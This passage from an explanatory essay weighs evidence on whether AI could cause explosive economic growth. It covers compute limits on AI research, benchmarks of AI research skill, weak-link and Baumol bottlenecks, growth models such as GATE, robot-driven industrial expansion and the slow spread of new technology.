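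That rate is so uncertain partly because researchers measure different things. The cost of running a model that reaches a given score on graduate-level science questions has fallen 3.2-fold a year, after removing the effect of better hardware. Hans Gundlach and colleagues instead retrained old model designs with and without individual innovations. They could account for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but most of it came from changes that help large models much more than small ones. Only a 2.6-fold gain over those eleven years was independent of scale. If that is the relevant figure, past software progress depended heavily on building larger models, and progress could stall if labs had to keep the same chips.

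### Does research need ever more chips?

AI systems that do research need computing power to run experiments as well as to run themselves. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs. If a lab had ten times as many AI researchers but no more chips for experiments, each researcher would have a tenth as much computing power for experiments. They might plan better experiments, or they might spend most of their time waiting for chips.

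The outcome depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution (σ) between research labour and computing power. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it from changes in the prices of the two inputs, but substitution looked either easy or almost impossible depending on how they set up the calculation. The answer depends partly on whether small experiments remain informative. If labs can test an idea on a small model and trust the result, clever researchers can save a lot of computing. If the test model has to grow along with the final one, a fixed stock of chips can run fewer useful experiments each year, and extra researchers help less and less.

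Tadepalli leaves experiments out of the model, so the 49 percent figure covers only whether AI labour could sustain an explosion. A severe shortage of computing power for experiments would lower the figure. New chips would ease the shortage, and labs have been adding them quickly, but an explosion that relied on new chips would no longer be software-only. It would depend partly on how fast people could build chip factories and data centres.

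Cunningham and colleagues also argue that AI could accelerate software progress while barely raising GDP. This could happen if AI became extremely good at improving software, where a computer can quickly check the result, but improved less at messier work that employers would pay for. The acceleration might also be brief. For example, if some code already gets half the possible speed out of a chip, AI can only double its speed, and the parts of the system that AI hasn't improved will soon limit further progress. Cunningham and colleagues grant that better software could later make AI better at messier work, for instance if AI discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

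### How well AI does research now

If chips for experiments are scarce, choosing good experiments becomes more valuable. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this skill on eight open-ended AI research problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI, the same for every participant, writes the code. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours of computing on a single high-end chip. Twenty-four human experts tried the problems under the same rules, at least two per problem, and the best human attempt served as the standard.

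Claude Opus 5.5 beat that standard, using computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The efficiency of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. For a lab that has to run its experiments one after another, doubling this efficiency helps as much as doubling the speed of its chips.

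The quality of models' final results has improved less dramatically, with scores doubling about every 15 months since 2023 and no sign of acceleration. Models now reach good solutions much sooner, but the best solutions they eventually find have not improved any faster than before.

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 final submissions for originality and found that every component already appeared in the published literature. Most of the more efficient attempts combined known methods. None of the human experts invented anything either, and 40 hours on one chip may be too little to test a really new idea, so this is weaker evidence against AI than it sounds. The experts did account for chance better than Claude Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment to see whether an improvement was luck. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and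 later ignored any gain smaller than that.

Research at a leading lab is also harder than these tests because labs use thousands of chips and often lack a clear measure of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. They also asked models to predict the results of experiments, which matters because a researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to use computing power to find it. The best models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the most accurate prediction that random variation allows. On the current trend, models would close 90 percent of the gap by October 2030.

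TasteVal gives contestants their research problems, so it doesn't test whether AI can choose problems worth solving. A separate Anthropic test, TASTE, comes closer. In it, models pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers supplied the correct answers for 92 pairs, and Anthropic estimates that other human researchers would agree with them 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, scored 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

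### Is AI research already accelerating itself?

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the whole feedback loop instead of single skills. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale. They estimate that a one-point gain requires algorithms about 15 percent better, which in turn require about 15 percent more research. Each point must therefore make AI research at least 15 percent more productive to provide the research needed for the next one.

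The actual figure has probably been lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. In spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9 percent per point over those 16 points. A gain of 15 percent per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would be about 4 percent per point.

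But the 15 percent threshold is uncertain too. It is based on algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year, while Cunningham and colleagues cite a newer estimate of ten times. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, and AI research would be past it by the engineers' own estimate.

The gain per point is also probably rising, because AI that can run a whole project helps researchers far more than AI that can only complete a line of code. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If that computing made research much more productive, the 9 percent figure is already out of date. The increase also means labs are putting more into research than assumed in the calculation, which would raise the threshold unless algorithms have also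 improved faster.

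## Could the tasks AI cannot do hold the whole economy back?

Computers have improved enormously without making the economy grow faster. Jones points out that a desktop machine now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s. Yet American growth has stayed near 2 percent a year. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert, and Jones considers deciding one of the weak links that hold growth back.

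The 13 percent threshold of Davidson and colleagues does not account for weak links. Their formula assumes that a task keeps the same weight in the economy as it gets cheaper, so endless progress on a small share of tasks can drive endless growth. If tasks are hard to substitute for one another, a task's weight shrinks as it gets cheaper, and AI would have to take over far more tasks to sustain such growth.

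### How one slow task limits the rest

The idea comes partly from the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather made its rubber seals, called O-rings, brittle. The shuttle would have exploded even if every other part had been perfect. The accident helped inspire Kremer's "O-ring" theory of economic development, published in 1993.

Economists usually write weak links with a constant-elasticity production function:

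Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each task that get done, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, here between tasks. If σ is below one, every task is essential. At σ = 0.5 the formula becomes much simpler:

Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …)

In a simple example, an economy has two tasks, and two units of each produce an output of one. If a machine raises the first task to a million units, output rises to just under two. Doubling both tasks to four units would raise output slightly more.

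Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out the gain when a group of tasks becomes free and unlimited. If those tasks account for a share s of all costs, output rises by the factor

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5 this is simply 1/(1−s).

| Tasks that become free | Output at σ = 0.3 | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
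| One third of GDP | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Half of GDP | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| Nine tenths of GDP | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

At σ = 0.5, unlimited software would make the economy only about 2 percent bigger. Jones and Tonetti use the one-third row for all the work that people could do remotely on a computer. With their preferred σ of 0.3, unlimited work of this kind would raise output by less than a fifth. At σ = 1, the gain from making any task unlimited is infinite, so the results depend heavily on the choice of elasticity.

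Jones and Tonetti base their low σ on studies of how easily businesses replace workers with machines. Most estimates are between 0.3 and 0.7, and they treat these as upper limits because the estimates include cases where a business gave a whole task to a machine. But the exact value is uncertain. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports that Jones's slides for a May 2026 talk put the gain from infinite software at 2 percent, which implies a σ of 0.5, while a later version of the paper uses 0.2. According to Conversable Economist, Jones's published essay gives a gain of only 19 percent from replacing all cognitive labour, even though it counts that labour as half of the economy's inputs. This also fits a σ of 0.2.

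These calculations also leave out the workers whose tasks AI takes over, who could do other work instead. If half the economy no longer needed its workers and machines, they could move to the other half and double its output. In the σ = 0.5 case, total output would then quadruple instead of doubling. In the remote-work case, it would rise by nearly 80 percent instead of 19 percent. Many programmers would be poor electricians, at least at first, so the actual gain would probably fall between the two figures in each case.

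### Baumol's cost disease

Weak links also affect prices and spending, through what economists call Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol. A haircut takes about as long as it did a century ago. But barbershops have to compete for workers with industries where machines have made labor much more productive, so wages rise and haircuts get more expensive compared with manufactured goods. If people still want about as many haircuts, a growing share of their spending goes to work that hardly gets more productive.

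In the two-task economy above, each task starts with half of all spending. Suppose output of the first task rises from two units to 200. Total output almost doubles, but the price of the first task falls so far that its share of spending drops to 1 percent. Doubling its output again would add only about half a percent to total output. Progress on that task could continue at the same pace for decades and barely raise GDP.

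Computers seem to have followed this path. Jones and Tonetti report that the share of American business income paid to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom, then fell to 3.0 percent as computers spread everywhere. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* points out that households spend many times more on housing, transport, health care or even restaurant meals than on computers. In the San Francisco Fed's transcript of a talk, *Chad Jones* (2025), Jones says growth is constrained by "what's essential and yet hard to improve."

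The falling share is good evidence that computers and other inputs are hard to substitute for one another. It is weaker evidence about AI that can do a whole job, because the computers in these figures mostly needed a person to operate them. Steady 2 percent growth also doesn't prove that computers achieved little. Jones suggests that growth might have slowed without inventions like electricity and computers. If so, AI could be the next invention that keeps it at 2 percent.

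### What if automation had stopped in 1950?

To measure how much weak links mattered in the past, Jones and Tonetti needed to know which tasks machines had taken over, and when. They used OpenAI's Deep Research tool to list a hundred or more essential tasks for each industry, all of which people could in principle do by hand, and to estimate how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. Jones and Tonetti call this a "heroic measurement".

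By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. In an average year they took over 1.7 percent of the tasks that people were still doing.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a business saves nothing at first by automating a task, because it switches as soon as the machine costs no more than the worker. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving at tasks that people get little better at. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' productivity at a given task grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. This excludes gains from better schooling, which the official statistics already subtract. They suggest that a graduate today without a computer is probably not much better at inverting matrices or writing essays than a graduate was in 1950.

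They divide productivity growth into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × machines' lead over people

Baseline growth covers people getting better at their tasks and anything else that automation doesn't explain. In private business, capital's share averaged 35 percent, so a lead of 3.6 points adds about 1.3 points a year. That is enough to account for TFP growth of 1.2 percent a year, and it leaves baseline growth at about −0.1 percent.

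If machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task, the tasks they already did would have become cheaper and cheaper. Capital's share of income would have shrunk almost to zero, instead of being 42 percent in 2023, so machines' lead over people would hardly have mattered. Jones and Tonetti find that stopping further automation in this way would have removed 87 percent of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023.

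That number is uncertain. With σ at 0.1 the loss falls to 57 percent, and with σ at 0.5 it rises to 134 percent, which would mean productivity had gone down. *Past Automation and Future*, Balsinde's summary of a February 2026 seminar on an earlier version of the paper, puts automation's contribution at only around half. The largest uncertainty is the AI tool's list of tasks. If machines actually took over tasks at half the estimated rate, their minimum lead over people drops from 3.6 points to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for lost growth in that case. The calculation also assumes that inventors would have improved machines just as quickly with no new tasks to use them on.

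If the finding is roughly right, it favours neither side in the argument about AI. It suggests that AI would add little to growth by getting better at tasks computers already do, but that growth depends on how quickly machines take over new tasks, and AI might speed that up a great deal.

### Two projections

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add the feedback loop between ideas and output to their model and let machines gradually take over more of both production and research. They run the model with two different speeds of automation.

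In one projection, AI continues the historical pattern of private business, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth rises to only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13 percent richer than if growth had stayed constant.

Whether machines can eventually do every task makes almost no difference to this projection for about 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines can take over everything, but if people must always do 3 percent of tasks, it eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. If the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, growth heads for 19 percent a year, though so slowly that nobody alive today would see it. That figure is very sensitive to the strength of the feedback loop, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.95. At 0.9 the rate would be 9 percent,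 and at 1 or more growth would have no upper limit.

In the other projection, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. Jones and Tonetti stress that this explosion is slow, taking about 40 years even under an extreme assumption. The projection is already wrong as a literal forecast, because growth in the model starts at 4.2 percent in 2020, more than double the historical trend. Jones and Tonetti regard the two projections as extremes and expect the truth to be a mixture of them.

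The fast projection changes a lot between versions. In Jones's May 2026 slides, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040. By 2050 people are 23.5 times as rich as they would be on the old trend, compared with 7.4 times in the March version. The slow projection barely changes, with growth only about a tenth of a percentage point higher.

Jones still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He also warns that weak links could bring AI's harms sooner than its benefits. Much faster growth requires improving nearly all of an economy's links, while a criminal can do great damage by breaking just one, for example by using AI to hack the financial system.

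### Can automation outrun the bottlenecks?

As machines take over more tasks each year, workers move to the tasks that remain. With more people working on each of those tasks, more of each gets done, which eases the bottleneck. In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation raises output per person by about x/(1−σ) percent a year, where x is the percentage of remaining human tasks automated each year and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. This holds as long as capital's share of income stays steady and displaced workers do their new tasks as well as the people already doing them.

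At the historical pace of 1.7 percent a year, the number of tasks that humans do halves about every 40 years. The formula gives the amount of growth that faster automation would produce.

| Time for human tasks to halve | Growth at σ = 0.2 | Growth at σ = 0.3 | Growth at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 2.2% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| 20 years | 4.4% | 5.1% | 7.2% |
| 10 years | 9.1% | 10.4% | 14.9% |
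| 5 years | 18.9% | 21.9% | 32.0% |

Growth of around 20 percent a year would require automation to run about eight times as fast as it has since 1950. At any given pace of automation, the elasticity matters less than the debate about it might suggest, although it also affects how quickly that pace increases. That is why Davidson and colleagues can include hard-to-automate tasks in their simulation and still get a singularity within six years. Their result depends on AI continuing to take over tasks quickly, whereas Jones and Tonetti's slow projection depends on automation staying close to its historical pace.

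The economy could grow fast for a long time even if AI could never do some tasks. On Jones and Tonetti's measure, people still do 19 percent of tasks. With σ at 0.3, output per person would end up roughly fourteen times as high if that share fell to 3 percent and stayed there. Spread over 20 years, that increase would mean growth of about 14 percent a year, and growth would slow only afterwards.

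*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) gives several reasons to expect automation to speed up. One is that people can aim research at the bottlenecks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a new idea improves machines across all tasks in fixed proportions, but in a real economy, inventors would earn the most by automating the bottlenecks. Inventors have always had that incentive, though, and the historical 1.7 percent already includes their efforts. Aiming research at the bottlenecks will change the outcome only if AI makes those tasks easier to automate than they were for earlier inventors.

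Coey also proposes adding AI workers to the model. Each task could then use machines, people or AI workers, and the stock of AI workers would grow with investment. This matters because the weak links depend on human labour, which grows slowly, and a company can add AI workers much faster than a country can raise and train people. But the AI workers have to be able to do the weak-link tasks. More AI programmers, for example, would relieve a shortage of electricians only by freeing some human programmers to retrain.

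His third objection is that Jones and Tonetti's estimates come from decades in which no machine could learn a wide range of tasks, and AI might change the numbers that their model treats as fixed. AI could help scientists build on earlier discoveries, which would lower β, or choose more promising experiments, which would raise the return to research effort. It could also make a nurse or electrician faster without replacing them, which would ease a bottleneck that machines can't remove. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than modeling them. So far, his critique shows that the slow projection could be wrong, but it doesn't provide a number to replace it.

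Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some jobs for decades, such as looking after a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring an old building, teaching kindergarten, closing a difficult business deal or playing sport for a living.

Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at every task the economy needs to grow, and that growth will reach at least 30 percent by 2040. Things like energy would then limit growth instead of human work, and the elasticity of substitution between human tasks and others would stop mattering.

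Nearly all of this disagreement is about robots. Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around the end of this decade. On that view, robot software already learns well enough and mostly needs more data and computing, so the remaining obstacles are ordinary hardware engineering. The main evidence for such rapid change is the growing length of the tasks that AI models can complete in METR's tests, and similar trends on other benchmarks. Those tests mostly involve computer work, and the two sides disagree about whether robots will improve at anything like the same rate.

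### A model with bottlenecks and very fast growth

Epoch AI built a simulation that includes bottlenecks and still produces very fast growth. *GATE* (2025), short for "Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model", connects progress in chips and algorithms to the share of work AI can do, and that share to the wider economy. Its default setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.6, which makes bottlenecks weaker than in Jones and Tonetti's model.

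Andrei Potlogea and Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, were surprised by how little automation it took to produce fast growth in the model. World growth could exceed 20 percent a year when AI could do only 30 percent of tasks, and it passed 30 percent a year once AI could do somewhere between 50 and 70 percent. A rough calculation with the weak-links formula shows how this can happen. If 30 percent of tasks became free at σ = 0.6 and the workers moved to the other tasks, output would rise to about 2.4 times its old level. If this took five years, growth would average almost 20 percent a year.

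They then added three obstacles:

- AI developers capture only part of the value they create, so they invest less.
- Investors see an even chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30 percent of tasks.
- Displaced workers can't move to other tasks at all.

With all three in place, growth was still 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation. Growth usually still accelerated greatly under much stricter bottlenecks. Potlogea and Ho concluded that people overrate Baumol effects as a limit on growth, and that it is hard to justify being very confident that explosive growth is impossible. They are equally critical of people who treat it as nearly certain.

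But the model's near-term figures are far too high. It predicts growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. It also puts the ideal investment in AI for 2025 at $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output, while the largest announced project came to $500 billion. Accounting for doubts about how far AI can go and for developers' weaker incentives lowers the ideal only to about 15 percent of world output. Potlogea and Ho list possible reasons for the gap, including fear of future regulation, but can't say which one explains most of it.

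This weakens the case against Baumol effects, because much of the model's growth comes from AI workers that people pay for with that investment. Some of GATE's other omissions strengthen the case, because they leave out possible sources of growth. The model has no general improvement in technology outside AI, and it doesn't allow AI software to improve explosively on its own. But it also doesn't explicitly model robotics or how slowly businesses adopt new technology, so it is little help in judging the physical work where Jones and Tonetti expect the most persistent weak links.

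## How fast could factories, experiments and adoption move?

Suppose an AI system works out the recipe for a much better battery. Before the battery can add to economic growth, engineers have to build test cells and charge and drain them for months to see how they age. Then a company has to build a factory, and carmakers have to redesign their cars around the new part. Even if AI could do all the thinking in an afternoon, the battery might still take years to reach the road. Some of that delay is physically unavoidable. The rest comes from shortages of workers and machines, or from organisations that are slow to change, and people disagree about how much of it AI could remove.

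### How much waiting can research avoid?

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI would probably drive a century of technological progress in a decade, even though some experiments can't be sped up. They use the idea production function with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. Because extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work, making discovery ten times as fast takes about 21.5 times as much research effort. Because ideas get harder to find, effort then has to grow by another 40 percent a year. The total increase required over ten years is roughly 600-fold. In their cautious scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches the effort of all human researchers.

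That calculation treats research as thinking alone. About 70 percent of research spending goes on people, so MacAskill and Moorhouse also try a version in which thinking makes up 70 percent of research, and physical work and equipment make up the rest. If only the thinking grows, it has to increase about 10,000-fold, which is still far less than the increase they expect.

But their formula lets thinking replace laboratories without limit. If the two are hard to substitute, like the weak links in production, a shortage of laboratories limits the speedup. At an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited thinking with no new laboratories would raise total research effort only 3.3 times and make discovery about 2.5 times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider another harsh case, in which extra researchers gradually run out of work they can do side by side. Ten million times the effort then speeds up discovery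 about 13 times, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that this case no longer clearly produces a century of progress in a decade.

Simulation can replace some experiments. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that determining these structures in laboratories would have taken millions of researcher-years. But drug designers need to know more than a protein's shape, and researchers still have to test the drugs on people.

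A trial that checks whether patients relapse within two years takes at least two years. Suppose a drug needs four years of design and laboratory work, then six years of trials. If AI cut the first four years to nothing, the drug would arrive in six years instead of ten. Running more trials in parallel would produce more drugs, but none would arrive sooner. After those six years, the larger flow of drugs would continue, so the trials would delay the speedup but not reduce it. The exception is research in which each experiment depends on the result of the last, because five two-year trials in a row take ten years however many researchers are available.

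Research would therefore speed up unevenly, with mathematics and computer science advancing much faster than drug development and particle physics. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the fast fields could advance enough to produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, even if medicine didn't advance at all. That may be true of technology on average, but as they note, it doesn't translate directly into productivity, because a field that advances quickly can shrink as a share of the economy.

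### Chips, data centres and power

If laboratories are the bottleneck, it matters how fast people can build more of them. The AI industry shows how fast people can build when money is plentiful. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Capacity to run AI agents grew faster, by 4.6 times in a year.

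Growth was even faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Power use has grown more slowly than computing because each new generation of chips does more with the same electricity. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the improvement at about 40 percent a year. At that rate, if computing grows 2.5-fold in a year, the power needed for new chips rises about 1.8-fold. The power capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. In November 2026 the largest was Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site, at about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI (2025) found that companies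 can build a site of this size in two years or less.

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that American spending on AI computing grew by more than 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025. An industry can't grow that fast for long without running into the limits of the economy around it. If it started at 1 percent of GDP, it would need about 80 percent after five years. Shortages have already begun to appear. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, report rising prices for things that data centres need, such as memory chips.

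### Robots that build robots

Data centres have grown quickly because a much larger economy supplies their steel, electricity and construction workers. To double every year or two, that whole economy would need far more workers than any country can raise and train. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI-controlled robots could provide the missing labour, in a process they call an industrial explosion. The robots would mine materials, assemble more robots, and build the factories, power plants and chip plants needed for the next round of expansion.

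Construction times give one estimate of how fast automated factories could multiply. New power plants and high-tech factories take one to three years to build, ignoring permits, and Tesla built its Shanghai factory in ten months. If a group of automated factories can build an equal number of new ones in two years, and three quarters of them work on expansion, the total grows 1.75-fold every two years and doubles about every two and a half years.

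Another estimate uses profits. A $100,000 robot that works almost around the clock can work roughly five times as many hours a week as a full-time worker. If it replaces workers who earn $50,000 a year, it does work worth $250,000 a year and recovers its price in under six months. Those profits wouldn't last, because wages for the same work would fall as robots multiplied. The calculation is therefore better evidence that investors would rush to fund robots than that the number of robots would keep doubling every six months.

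Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses a more thorough method. AGI here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Binder starts from input-output tables, in which the US government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and from companion tables of the equipment and buildings each industry uses. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such a system can expand. If there were only one industry, the formula would be

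growth rate = (1 − a)/b − δ

Here a is the value of the materials and energy the industry uses up to make a dollar of output, b is the value of the equipment it needs to produce a dollar of output a year, and δ is the share of equipment that wears out each year. With made-up values of 0.5 for a, 0.5 for b and 0.1 for δ, output grows by 90 percent a year. With 402 industries, the calculation gives the fastest rate at which they can all grow together without running short of one another's products.

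Binder finds that an economy using American production methods from 2017, with robots in place of workers, could double its physical output about once a year. Robots and chips are such a small part of the total that even a tenfold increase in their cost would hardly change that rate.

This is much faster than the 5 percent growth that full automation would give at today's American ratio of output to capital if people saved a quarter of output. The main reason is the difference in saving, since the same ratio would give 35 percent if people reinvested everything. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from leaving out houses, shops and offices, because a machine economy can expand without them.

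| Basis of the estimate | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Profits from $100,000 robots | Under 6 months |
| Input-output tables, everything reinvested | About 1 year |
| The same, with construction delays | Well under 2 years |
| Input-output tables, half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| Input-output tables, without fossil fuels | Closer to 2 years |
| Factories that take two years to build | 2.5 years |

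Growth could be faster still if producers adapted to it. Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, an interview with Binder, suggests that a fast-growing economy would use cheap, disposable infrastructure. In an economy that doubles every year, today's power plants would supply only about 3 percent of electricity after five years, so building plants to last forty years would make little sense. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite fruit flies, which can double their total mass in less than a week, as evidence that complicated machinery can copy itself very quickly. But fruit flies feed on ready-made organic matter and don't need mines or chip plants.

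Raw materials would limit growth only later. Mining is only about 1 percent of output in Binder's tables, so even much costlier ore would do little to slow growth. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. Copper could also run short. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that raising world energy use a hundredfold with solar panels would take about 20 billion tons of copper, roughly three times known and estimated resources. Producers would have to mine poorer ore or find designs that use less copper.

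The start would be slow, because the world has few autonomous robots and the machine tools to make more are scarce. In Binder's simulation of the transition, investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, and the prices of physical goods rise at first. Electricity supply takes about four years to double, then another two to double again. Robot production goes from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years.

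All these estimates assume robots that can do the work of miners, builders and machinists, and no such robots exist yet. MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots in 2025 to an extremely drunk person's. Binder thinks the main thing missing is control. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through robotic arms. These examples are good evidence that fairly simple hardware can do skilled work when someone competent steers it, but they don't show how soon AI will steer a robot as well as a surgeon does.

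### Why new technology has taken decades to spread

The spread of a technology from first use to ordinary use, which economists call diffusion, has been slow in the past. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882. According to the economic historian Paul David, electric motors still provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and took about another 20 years to reach half. Factories had used one big steam engine to drive every machine through shafts and belts, and replacing the engine with an electric motor gained them little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could rearrange the building around the flow of work. Many owners waited to make this change until their old plant wore out. Computers followed a similar course, and about 25 years passed between the first commercial microprocessor in 1971 and the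 productivity revival of the late 1990s.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to follow the same pattern. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI methods can improve very fast, but that building useful products takes longer and changing how organisations operate takes longer still. A hospital that adopts an AI system has to learn where it fails, redesign jobs around it, and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. A better model doesn't necessarily speed up any of this. They therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, at the pace that organisations change.

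How slow adoption affects growth depends on the kind of technology. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, use the light bulb as an example of an invention that raises growth only while it is spreading. If AI were like that and eventually made the economy 50 percent bigger, it would add about 1 percentage point to annual growth if adoption took 40 years, or about 8 points if it took five. If AI also kept improving and leading to further inventions, as electricity did, slow adoption would mostly postpone the gains.

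So far, people have taken up AI fastest where one person can decide to use it. Epoch AI found that the share of new mathematics papers acknowledging AI use rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August. Companies have been slower. Clark Center's *AI and Growth* cites a survey in which about a third of respondents said their companies had begun to expand AI programs beyond the pilot stage. In mid-2026, Carollo and colleagues found that adoption was growing rapidly but most American firms used AI lightly or not at all.

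Binder argues that the comparison with electricity will stop working once AI can do whole jobs. Factories had to reorganise around the electric motor, but an AI worker could learn how a company already works, as a skilled new employee does, and companies know how to hire. This is a strong argument about future AI, but it doesn't describe current models. In a November 2026 test that Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises, six models tried real tasks from Epoch's own office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Until models meet that standard, companies have to work around their weaknesses, and Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits the evidence better.

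### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas agree that AI capabilities are exploding, but they expect the economy to respond with "long and variable lags." They think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They argue that such growth would require five things at once: AI automates work across the whole economy, people keep spending on what it automates, there are enough buyers and investment, cyberattacks do no large damage, and AI automates research.

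Economy-wide automation looks like the most demanding of these, because AI has advanced much further in computer work than in physical work. The best reply is that growth might reach double digits well before AI can do everything. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, describes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15 percent a year. Moll and Imas cite the same model in support of their own view, because only this scenario reaches double-digit growth. The result is also hard to reconcile with Jones's calculation that replacing all cognitive labour would raise GDP by 19 percent in total, since GDP growing at 15 percent a year would rise by more than that within two years. The difference may be partly because displaced workers in the newer model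 can move to other occupations.

The worry is that as a product gets cheaper, its share of spending shrinks, so further progress on it adds little to GDP. This happened with computers and with corn. *On Not Feeling the AGI* quotes the economist Benjamin Jones (not the growth theorist Charles Jones) on an Illinois farmer who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine. Corn became so cheap that the effect on GDP was modest.

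Machines, unlike corn, can be used to make more machines. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, most output is equipment, materials and energy for further expansion, so it doesn't depend on consumer demand. Consumer demand also has plenty of room to grow. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But machines would get cheaper too, and Binder deliberately doesn't convert the results into GDP. Physical output could double every year while measured GDP grew much more slowly, in which case Binder could be right and so could Moll and Imas.

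Investors may still refuse to pay for the expansion. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026) warns that productivity may need to nearly triple to justify a $1 trillion bet on AI, which could otherwise become the largest misallocation of capital in history. So far, though, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI models' output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, and that the largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since the release of GPT-4 in 2023. But demand for AI services at today's prices is only weak evidence that investors would finance a robot economy. Binder relies more on rivalry between countries, since one that reinvested less than its competitors would soon have a much smaller industrial base.

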